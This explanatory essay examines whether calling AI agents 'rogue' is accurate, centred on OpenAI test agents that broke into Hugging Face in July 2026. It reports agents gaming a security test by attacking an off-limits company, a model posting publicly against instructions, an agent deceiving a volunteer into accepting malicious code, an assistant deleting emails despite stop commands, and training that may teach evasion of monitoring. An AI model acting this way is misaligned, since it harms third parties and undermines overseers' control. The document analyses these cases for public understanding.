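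### Rogue traders and the law of agency

One reply is that regulators and courts have still held banks responsible when traders were called rogue. Kweku Adoboli, a trader at the Swiss bank UBS, lost about $2.3 billion through unauthorised trades and went to prison for fraud. Britain's financial regulator also fined UBS £29.7 million because its controls were poor. In France, Jérôme Kerviel's trades cost Société Générale €4.9 billion, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

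English law on employees who break the rules is older still. In 1862 a court held a London bus company liable for the damage caused when one of its drivers pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus. The company had given its drivers cards forbidding this, but the driver was still doing the job it employed him to do, only in a forbidden way. In 1900 the same company escaped liability for an injury caused by a conductor driving a bus, because nobody had shown that driving was part of his job.

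By this standard, the July agents resemble the driver more than the conductor, because OpenAI had assigned them to break into software and they did so at the wrong company. The fact that they exceeded their authority would not by itself protect an employer in OpenAI's position.

However, courts can't apply these rules directly to software, because it is not an employee and can't commit a legal wrong for which an employer would be liable. They generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. In a case decided in 2024, Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

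A civil claim over an agent's break-in would therefore probably depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care and whether it could have foreseen the harm. Calling the agent "rogue" would help the company only if the word meant that the harm was unforeseeable. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. If that report is right, and the company called its agents rogue, that might help the victim's case, because the company would be conceding that its controls had failed.

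The word "rogue" could help a company more in a criminal case. American law on computer intrusion generally requires intentional access to a computer. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers illegally. A company could respond that its agents "went rogue", meaning that nobody there had intended the break-in.

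The reply about traders is correct about the law, but it doesn't fully answer Seth and Ahmed. A rogue trader can go to prison, but when people blame rogue software, the blame falls on nobody, so any blame the company avoids disappears. Experiments would have to test whether readers blame companies less when they see the word "rogue".

### Obedience

Alan Woodward, the security professor who rejected the word "rogue", gave Stokel-Walker a short reason. People had asked the system to do something, and it did it. Daily Friend's *Five days in July* (2026) reports that the economics writer Noah Smith also thinks the agents were not rebellious. The argument has three steps:

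1. To go rogue is to stop doing what one was told.
2. OpenAI told the agents to solve a test, and their actions were means to that end.
3. So the agents did what they were told and did not go rogue.

An example from Axios fits this argument. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant found that the gym's booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove a stranger from the list. It did exactly what its owner had asked, but harmed the stranger in doing so.

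Some writers conclude that obedience is a greater danger than disobedience. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* cites trading programs that set off a market crash by pursuing only speed and profit. It similarly describes HAL 9000 as a system that removed obstacles to its assigned goal. Trend Micro's label for HAL, "accidental rogue AI", can also be correct, because a system may pursue its assigned goal while breaking every limit that people cared about.

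The obedience argument fails where a system broke an explicit instruction, as the OpenAI model did when it posted to public GitHub. Even the July agents, the usual example of excessive obedience, broke their one stated rule about method and attacked a company they had recognised as off limits, so a genie who misunderstands a wish is a poor comparison for them.

Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn't rebellion. It's obedience*, gives a version of the argument that seems to cover these cases too. He writes that a rogue AI does exactly what people told it to do, "or what it was allowed to do". But "allowed" here partly means whatever the system's permissions and tools made possible, and few people would call an action obedient just because nothing prevented it. Trent also reports tests in which advanced models frequently overrode human control when that helped them finish a task. Those results suggest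 that the models prioritized the task over human supervision, which is not what most people mean by obeying.

In the case that looks most like open defiance, it is unclear whether the agent disobeyed. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her agent delete her emails in bulk despite her repeated commands to stop. This appears to be the OpenClaw case in which the assistant lost its original instruction when it shortened its history. The model could have disobeyed Yue's commands to stop only if the harness added them to its prompt while the agent was still working. If they were waiting in a queue, the fault lay in the design of the stop function.

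Seth's example is stronger than Woodward's. He said Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The argument from obedience holds for those misconfigured tests, as long as the models had no sign that the targets were real. But it is wrong about the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, because the institute says it had not specifically prompted this behaviour.

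### Mind

Another objection is that software has nothing to rebel with:

1. To go rogue is to rebel.
2. Only something with intentions can rebel.
3. Present AI systems have no intentions.
4. So they can't go rogue.

*A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the American privacy organisation EPIC, states the third premise most bluntly, claiming that generative AI cannot "feel, understand, or intend anything". CEPA's *When You Talk to Your Pet Brick, Does It Talk Back* compares talk of AI that "escapes" to the old habit of naming ships and swords, and describes the real trouble as an engineering problem.

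The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio gives a more specific reason for caution in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. Nearly all of the "1,200 agents" were the same model, run repeatedly. Running a model 1,000 times, he writes, can mean 1,000 chances to catch a mistake or to make the same one. On Salvaggio's account, the figure of 700 mostly reflects how often one model produces similar output in similar conditions. A reader who pictures 700 individuals joining a revolt will instead think that something persuaded each of them.

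One reply rejects the first premise. Sailors call an unusually large wave a rogue wave without thinking the sea has turned against them. Hobbhahn uses "rogue" in much the same way, for behaviour that went far outside what anyone intended. The argument about minds doesn't apply to that use, though it does apply when readers still think of rebellion, as some clearly do.

A more ambitious reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024. He described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out the behaviour from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its designer meant it to, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, in four steps:

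1. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it can detect.
2. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose.
3. Assume that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.
4. Predict that action.

People do this when they play against a chess computer. They can predict its next move far better by assuming that it "wants" to win and "sees" the threat to its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett liked to cite a programmer who said that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. No line of the program contained that rule, but the description was useful to anyone playing against it.

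Dennett's intentional stance gives people a reason to use words like "tried" and "sought" for AI agents, but only as far as those words help predict what the agents do. By that standard, "they tried to pass by forbidden means" describes the July agents much better than "they rebelled". If the agents wanted to pass the test and believed that the scorer would check how they got their flags, an observer would expect them to try to find out how the scorer worked, and METR concluded that this was the main reason for the attack. If they wanted to be free of OpenAI, an observer would expect plans to avoid shutdown or hide from the staff, but METR found that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people.

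The intentional stance therefore justifies much of the ordinary language about agents, but not the use of "rogue" to mean rebellious. It also commits its users to more than some of them want. Dennett thought that having beliefs was nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, so he would not have accepted "it only behaves as if it believes" as a safe middle position.

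### The Associated Press guidance

This old philosophical dispute reached newsrooms in September 2026. The American news agency Associated Press (AP) publishes a stylebook that many outlets follow. On 23 September, its editors posted a reminder that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told writers to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*.

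The advice dates from 2023. AP announced its first chapter on AI that August, according to Fortune (2023), and Meir wrote for the agency in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that journalists should not attribute human characteristics to these systems or use gendered pronouns for them. An entry reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI* said that the systems have no thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do. The 2026 post added wanting and understanding to the list. By then, AI systems were doing much more that looked like both.

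Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, objected that a style book should not make such confident "metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that an AP film review had described Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. People use mental language all the time "without literal commitment", he wrote, and a style guide should distinguish between using a word and meaning it literally.

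Shevlin's general point is close to the weaker, "as if" reading of the intentional stance. His example is less convincing, because everyone in the cinema knows that Optimus Prime is fictional and that he really does mourn within the story. Someone who reads in a newspaper that an AI system "wanted" to escape has no similar cue for how to interpret the word and may well take it literally.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, went further and claimed that AI systems "clearly think and understand". He argued that a definition of thinking must be wrong if it excludes systems that can solve Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Landymore notes that OpenAI's claim to have solved one is controversial. Even if Ball is right about thinking, a system might understand a proof without wanting freedom or anything else, and "want" is the word on AP's list that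 matters most for "rogue".

Readers may want to know that Rozenshtein, Shevlin and Ball all work for companies that sell AI, though this doesn't make them wrong. AP weakened its position by basing sensible advice on a disputed claim about minds. The editors could have told journalists to avoid "wants" and "understands" because experts disagree about whether the words apply. The Russian technology site iXBT reads the guidance roughly this way in *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»* ("Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?"), and suggests replacing "the system understands the task" with a phrase meaning that the system correctly interprets the request and gives a result. But interpreting is hardly less mental than understanding, so even careful writers find such words hard to avoid.

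The September post, as Landymore quotes it, did not mention "rogue", and AP itself had used the word in a July headline about models that "broke free from human control". Anika Collier Navaroli, who answers journalists' questions about technology in a magazine column, extends the argument to "rogue". In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), she recalls a young relative who got onto a hotel's wireless network because the password was only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment", she argues, so nobody should say it of software. But the comparison leaves out the main point, which is permission. The child's family was staying at the hotel and was presumably welcome to use the network. If the child had got into another guest's bank account, the adults would have used stronger words.

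Navaroli also passes on AP's advice that journalists should explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it might affect. This advice is more useful than the ban. Readers learn none of these things from "an AI went rogue", but "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face" tells them who built the system, what it did and whom it affected.

### Negligent design

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology for a general audience, thinks the July attack shows carelessness and nothing stranger. In Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue*, the argument is about how developers build these systems:

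1. Developers train language models to produce plausible text, and a plausible plan may still be one that people would find unacceptable.
2. An agentic system carries out such plans with powerful tools, often with nobody checking them.
3. So unacceptable actions are a predictable result of running these systems unsupervised.
4. Someone who runs such a system anyway is negligent, and the system isn't rebelling.

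He compares it to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog in the hope it will tidy the garden. If the dog jumps the fence and damages cars in the street, people say it was stupid to attach something dangerous to a dog, not that the dog has gone rogue.

Newport contrasts language-model agents with three other powerful systems: Tesla's self-driving software, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), and Cicero (which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy). He says none of these gives anyone reason to fear that it will go rogue, because they make and judge plans differently. But AlphaFold can only output protein structures, and Cicero can only send messages and moves within a game. These limits might explain their good record just as well as their design does. Researchers also later documented cases in which Cicero misled its allies, although Meta had tried to make it honest.

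The strongest reply is that his first premise leaves out much of the training. When a model learns from existing text, the procedure adjusts its settings, θ, to make that text as probable as possible:

maximise E[log P(text; θ)]

Here E stands for an average, taken over the training text. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average score, R, of the model's own attempts:

maximise E[R(attempt)]

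If an automatic checker gives 1 for a captured flag and 0 otherwise, an ordinary solution and a bizarre one get the same score if both end with a flag. The second formula doesn't include plausibility. Newport mentions this later training but describes it as a way to emphasise some responses over others, too crude to teach human norms. Even if it is too crude for that, it can teach a model to keep trying things until something works.

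Michael Cohen, who studies reinforcement learning, made the theoretical case with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in *Science* in 2024, arguing that a sufficiently capable system trained to maximise a reward would have an incentive to stop people from withholding it. The July agents were nowhere near such a system. But in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos takes a similar view of the incident itself, saying that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise. Zvi also places the cause in training, and concludes in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better barriers won't be enough without a change in the training process, and that nobody knows how to make that change.

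Salvaggio agrees that training on checkable answers matters a great deal, but still describes the result as text prediction. He says developers reward the words that tend to lead to right answers, so the model produces more words like "perhaps", which lead it to try new approaches. The two sides may never agree on whether to call this "pursuing a goal", but both expect that a model trained this way will tend to look for another route when the obvious one is blocked.

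If the reply succeeds, it changes Newport's explanation of the behavior but not his conclusion about who is at fault. A better comparison would be a dog whose owner had, for years, given it a treat whenever it cleared a patch of weeds, no matter how it did so. The jump over the fence would then be less random than Newport suggests, and the owner would be at fault for the training as well as for the weedwhacker.

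This weakens Newport's practical advice more. If language models were only unpredictable, a company could solve the problem by monitoring them or using another kind of system. But if training also strengthens their tendency to look for ways around obstacles, more capable models may find more such ways, including ways to evade monitoring. Newport's account leaves out this reason for alarm, which does not depend on models rebelling.

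### Commercial interest

Newport ends on motive, writing that it is "good business to keep us scared instead of angry". Others make similar arguments, which come to this:

1. AI companies gain money and prestige when people believe their products are extraordinarily powerful.
2. A story about an AI that went rogue makes the product look extraordinarily powerful.
3. So the companies have a reason to encourage such stories, and news outlets have a reason to print them.
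4. So readers should distrust the word.

EPIC says that developers play up the autonomy of their products to support their revenue, and that frightening headlines may bring news outlets more views. Commentators also gain attention this way. The Free University of Brussels (VUB) published a professor's account of how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went viral by calling the July agents three successive "AI civilisations".

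Much of what is known about the July incident doesn't fit the theory that OpenAI staged the story for publicity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI's own post didn't use the word "rogue". Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much as it did, or to let outside researchers examine the incident. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom is troubled by people who are so sure AI agents can't act outside their users' intentions that, when it happens, they call it all lies.

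OpenAI also held back its own work. It announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model after internal safety tests. A company that only wanted attention could have got it without doing either. These decisions are good evidence that people inside the company took the danger seriously, though a pause can also improve a company's reputation, and they don't show that "rogue" is the right word for the danger.

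A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. An expert quoted in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* makes this point and says that readers should separate "the technical evidence from the marketing narrative". For the July attack, readers can do this by relying on what Hugging Face and METR found and being more suspicious of OpenAI's adjectives.

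### Other ways to say it

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie have worked on the alternatives in more detail than most. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they argue that describing AI in human terms puts the system "in the driver's seat" and hides the people who build and use it. They are wary even of the word "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can fail to do so.

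They revive a test from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he criticised colleagues who gave part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. The test works well on "went rogue". If a reporter called what the agents did in July "event G0034" and listed what the evidence shows, the list would include unauthorised access, a broken rule about method and the developer's failure to notice, but not a wish to be free.

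In their guide *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and making people the ones who act in the sentence. They admit that the resulting descriptions can be longer and a little clunky. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* also recommends more operational language, partly because it helps organisations that buy AI systems.

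Making people the subject of every sentence can also mislead. "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" puts responsibility on the company, but many readers would conclude that somebody there had ordered the attack, when the most important fact about the incident is that nobody did. Any accurate sentence about it has to include the software's part in the action.

"Took unauthorised actions" gives readers something they can check and, unlike "went rogue", doesn't suggest rebellion. Scientific American's article on the UK tests, *AI agents went rogue again*, uses both wordings. The headline says that the agents went rogue "with a heap of deception", and the line below it says that they took unauthorised actions. Headline writers will probably keep using "rogue" because it is short.

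### One headline, rewritten three ways

Cameron wrote about the July attack under the headline "OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack". The table compares this headline with three other versions of about the same length.

| Headline | What it tells readers about the system | What it tells readers about OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack | A single agent broke away by its own doing, perhaps rebelliously | It has confessed to something, but the agent caused the hack |
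| OpenAI security test spills over into Hugging Face's systems | Almost nothing; AI may not have been involved | It was running a test, and there was some sort of accident |
| OpenAI fails to contain hacking software, which attacks Hugging Face | It is a dangerous tool that acted without a direct order | It had a duty to contain the software and didn't |
| OpenAI's test agents break limits and hack Hugging Face before staff notice | There were several agents, and they acted outside limits | It set the limits and ran the test, and its staff missed the breach |

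The version about a spillover doesn't describe the agents in human terms at all, and it is the least informative of the four. Higgins and Newport would probably prefer the one about containment. It is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that the agents had recognised the limit they were crossing, which is what worries Hobbhahn and Zvi. The last version is two words longer than Cameron's and keeps both parts of the story. Someone could still read "break limits" as defiance, but the article can explain which limits they were and who set them.

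## What the terms do to public understanding of risk

Critics and defenders of "rogue" both make claims about how the word affects readers. Seth and Ahmed worry that such language draws attention away from the people responsible, and Newport thinks that companies gain when the public is scared instead of angry. Experiments could test these causal claims, but none found so far varies the word "rogue" or "agentic" itself. Researchers have tested related wording, such as "agent" against "tool", with mixed results.

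### What people expect from an "agent"

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that more than 90 per cent of Americans have heard of AI. But people can know about AI in general without knowing what an "AI agent" will do when they give it a task.

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) first collected 102 consumer products marketed as AI agents, whether or not the products had the technical properties of one. The advertised uses fell into three overlapping groups: operating other software for the user, producing things such as slides or websites, and doing research or giving advice. A shopper therefore can't tell from the word "agent" whether a product will log in to their accounts or just make a slide deck.

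They then watched 31 people attempt two tasks each with either OpenAI's Operator or a competitor, Manus. The possible tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, and decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

Many participants were unsure how much to type, which led to the hesitation that Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling". Some typed only the first step of the task and planned to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others tried to prevent mistakes with a very detailed opening prompt. One participant said, "You've got to sit there and make sure that your initial prompt is perfect."

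People misjudged the agents in both directions. The same participant expected to have to supply material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research itself. When Operator asked another participant to "take over" the browser to sign in to a website, they thought it was asking them to make the slides and complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. One blamed their own ignorance of the product. Someone who can't tell that an agent has stalled would also find it hard to notice when it does too much.

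The participants still liked the products. Average usability scores across tasks and agents ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, though novelty may have raised them somewhat. Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, so they expect the problems to be worse in ordinary use.

The study doesn't show how common prompt gambling is, because it gives no count of the people who did it. It also had no comparison group using a chatbot. Because the researchers didn't vary the definition of "agent", the study can't test Lassiter and Bent's claim that unclear definitions shape what users expect.

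People can also see agency in systems that engineers would call chat models. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a companion chatbot called Day, for about 75 hours in total. One said, "It has a mind of its own." The researchers had given Day conversational goals hidden from the participants. When it kept asking about the same subject, people were more inclined to think it had intentions. When it said it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was taking over. After the researchers revealed the instructions behind this behaviour, some participants felt more in control and others felt disenchanted.

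So a chatbot with no access to anyone's accounts can seem more wilful, because of how it talks, than an agent that silently deletes files, even though the agent can do far more damage. Yun and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient (able to feel or experience things). Some readers of "rogue AI" stories therefore already hold a belief that makes rebellion seem possible.

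Survey questions can blur the same distinction. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 200 American adults rated how far current AI agents "act with purpose and follow their own intentions". Someone who gives a high rating might mean only that agents pursue the goals users give them, or that agents have plans of their own.

### The same system under different names

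Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments on names for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one of ten terms and rated statements about what it named, such as that it "is controllable by humans". They rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable than "computer", "computer program" and "robot". They also attributed more human characteristics to it than to most of the other terms.

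The choice of term accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in ratings of controllability and of human-likeness alike. But participants saw only the term, with no description of a system. Someone asked about a "computer" may have pictured a laptop, which is easier to control than many AI systems. Part of the effect may therefore come from participants thinking of different things.

The second experiment avoids most of that problem. In it, 622 people read a short story in which a system makes a decision about a worker called Chris "autonomously without human intervention". The system either assigned him a machine to check or judged his performance from recordings of his calls. Only the system's name changed, and a comparison group read about a human manager instead.

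Overall, participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", but the effect depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for trust and fairness when the system judged Chris's performance, and the worst when it assigned him work. Each of the 14 combinations of name and task had only about 44 participants, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The study found no effect of the name on answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

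In the first experiment, the name also made no significant difference to people's ratings of whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the direct comparison may have led people to treat every term as meaning "not a human". The experiments did not test "agent", but the results make it plausible that the word would change how controllable a system seems, at least to people who know nothing else about the system.

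A later study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), tested wording closer to "agentic". It used short advertisements for 16 imaginary products, each described in human-like terms in one version and plain terms in another. The 954 participants chose between pairs of similar products, one described each way. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description.

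The researchers tested several kinds of human-like language, including "agency" wording, which described the software as doing things such as monitoring or choosing. In the first round, people deciding which self-driving vehicle they would trust for themselves split almost evenly, 162 to 152, in favour of the agency wording. Words about thinking, such as "know" and "decide", did better in that round, with 363 of 642 choices (57 per cent). The researchers had assigned each kind of wording to particular products, so they swapped the assignments in the second round. They concluded that the combination of product type and kind of wording mattered more than human-like language in general.

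Inie and Bender recommend avoiding human-like descriptions of AI, so it would be hard to attribute this result to a bias in favour of such language. However, the study measured trust in imaginary products, so it provides no direct evidence about fear after a real incident.

Cheng and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Another 8 per cent compared it to a robot, sometimes the Terminator, 4 per cent to a genie or similar figure, and 0.5 per cent (57 people) to a thief.

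To measure how human-like each answer was, the researchers used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit best:

A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

A score above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" gets a positive score because "he is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Comparisons with assistants, teachers and friends became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines less common. The metaphors became warmer but suggested slightly less competence.

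A person who compares AI to a teacher doesn't necessarily believe that it has a mind, so the rise is weaker evidence about beliefs than about language. Cheng and colleagues also found that the metaphors helped predict people's trust in AI, but they didn't assign anyone a metaphor, so people may trust AI because they think of it as a friend, or call it a friend because they already trust it. The last answers were also collected before most of the advertising for "agentic AI" and two years before the July 2026 attack.

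### Agent or tool, and who gets the blame

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500, after estimating its value at $10,000. Christie's told the public that "an artificial intelligence" had created it. Obvious, a Parisian art collective, had chosen and printed the image and put it up for sale. The collective kept all the money, giving none to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose published code it appears to have adapted.

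In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on this kind of case. At least 320 participants, judging by the reported statistics, read a story about how a piece of AI art was made. The story described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist in its own right, and it ended with either a prestigious sale or a fine for breach of copyright.

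People who read the "agent" version gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist who used it, which is the kind of shift critics of "rogue" predict. But these readers also gave more responsibility to the technologist who created the learning algorithm. The pattern was the same for praise and blame, and when participants divided an award or a fine of $400,000 among the humans. The human-like description therefore moved responsibility from the user to the developer, rather than reducing it for all the humans.

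OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents in the July attack, so the results from Epstein and colleagues don't show whether readers would blame the company more or less if they read that its agents "went rogue". The wording might matter more when a small business buys an agent from a large AI company and the agent deletes a customer's records. Saying "the agent went rogue" could then lead readers to blame the AI company more and the business less.

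The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "agent", because the "agent" version also described the AI in more human terms. The effect may come from the whole description. People may also judge responsibility for a break-in differently from authorship of a painting.

### Human-like wording and loss of control

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of critics' fears about human-like language. The researchers recruited American adults between January and May 2026 and kept the 815 responses from people who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles, and answered similar questions again.

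Each article was about either language models or recommendation systems and came in two versions. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" texts.

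The researchers compared the two versions with Bayes factors:

BF = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the results are ten times as likely if the wording has an effect as if it has none. A factor of 1/10 means that they are ten times as likely if it has none, and a factor near 1 means that the data don't favor either possibility. The measure is useful here because an ordinary significance test can't distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

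| Opinion measured | Human-like wording, both technologies together | Human-like wording, language models only | Doomsday texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's responsibility for harm | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Little or no change |
| The AI's own responsibility | Little or no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Humans losing control of AI | Little or no effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
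| Whether testing can make AI safe | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Less confidence |
| AI's overall effect on society | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | More negative |

The result for developers counts against the claim that human-like language by itself shifts blame away from companies. But the results on language models alone are inconclusive about how far people hold the AI itself responsible and whether they think humans may lose control, which are two of the opinions that matter most to the dispute over "rogue".

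In that comparison, only 175 people read the human-like version and 162 read the plain one. By the usual rule of thumb, a comparison of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary between people). It could easily miss a smaller effect, which could still matter when millions of people read the same headline.

Hou and colleagues chose neutral explanatory articles to separate the wording from arguments for or against AI. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the articles are less like the news in July 2026 because they don't describe anyone losing data. "Rogue" also suggests wrongdoing more strongly than "think" or "decide" does. The null result for milder words in neutral articles therefore doesn't rule out an effect of "rogue" in alarming ones.

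The results from the Doomsday group show that a single reading session can change some opinions. They don't show how much of the change came from the articles' content and how much from their wording, because the researchers kept the articles' dramatic language, including a "clock ticking", and no comparison group read the same warnings in a calmer style.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an analysis of news coverage, found that phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common after ChatGPT's release. People who have seen such phrases for years may not react to a few more pages of them, even if the phrases affected them earlier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of human-like language, concludes that controlled and long-term research is still needed to find out whether such framing has lasting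 effects.

### Frightening headlines and everyday harms

Some critics worry instead that stories about AI escaping human control distract people from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the second also included Britons.

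Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about threats to humanity's survival, present harms, or benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ.

Headlines about AI threatening human survival made people rate it as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms, though the evidence for this was weak in the third experiment.

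The second experiment is a partial exception. People who had read about threats to survival rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many comparisons, this result fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it. Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

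These results make the distraction argument against "rogue" stories look weak, at least for what people say in a survey straight after reading. They don't show how editors or politicians divide their attention. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but kept the style constant, so the results also can't show how rewording a story about the same event would affect readers.

The effect of wording on support for regulation is even less clear. Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment included questions about AI policy, but their article focuses on ratings of risk. Research on crime, cited by Cheng and colleagues, suggests that metaphors can affect policy views. People who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who read about it as a "beast", who leaned towards punishment.

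The adjective "rogue" owes much to a beast, the rogue elephant. If the same effect occurs with AI, readers of "rogue" stories might want someone to punish or delete the system, while readers of a story about poor permissions might want rules for companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that people may call for a "rogue" chatbot to be deleted when they should be holding humans accountable. Whether the word makes people more likely to call for this is still a guess.

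### Separating the words from the events

Opinion polls can't settle these questions by themselves. Suppose 40 per cent of people said in June 2026 that they were very worried about losing control of AI, and 55 per cent said so in September. The increase of 15 points would combine several things:

change in worry = effect of the events + effect of the words + effect of everything else

The two percentages don't show how much of the increase was due to the word "rogue". The July attack would have worried many people however reporters described it, and in the same months OpenAI paused some of its training and industry figures called for a slowdown.

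The wording of the poll also matters, because answers to a question about fear of "rogue AI" don't show whether respondents are thinking of human extinction or a deleted mailbox. In a more specific question, Hou and colleagues ask whether people agree that once AI systems are sufficiently advanced, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". But someone could find the July attack alarming without changing their answer, because OpenAI was able to switch its agents off.

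An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the events by varying both. Researchers could write two news stories about an invented AI company. In one, the company's agent posts a harmless file on a public website against instructions. In the other, the agent breaks into another company and copies private data. For each story, half of the readers would see a headline saying that the agent "went rogue" and half would see one saying that it "took unauthorised actions", with the same article underneath.

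| | Harmless post | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| "Went rogue" | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| "Took unauthorised actions" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The difference between groups 2 and 4 would show the effect of the word on readers of the break-in story, since the facts are the same. The difference between groups 3 and 4 would show the effect of the event, since the wording is the same. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, each group would need about this many people:

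n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

A study with four groups would need almost 1,600 people in total. To detect an effect half as large, it would need about 6,300, which is still fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

The questions should test understanding as well as fear. Fear may be justified, so a rise in worry doesn't by itself show that a headline misled readers. It would be more informative to ask participants whether an employee ordered the action, whether the agent had permission, and whether it wanted to be free. Researchers could then ask who was responsible and which rules participants would support, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. Some participants should see only the headline, as many people do online.

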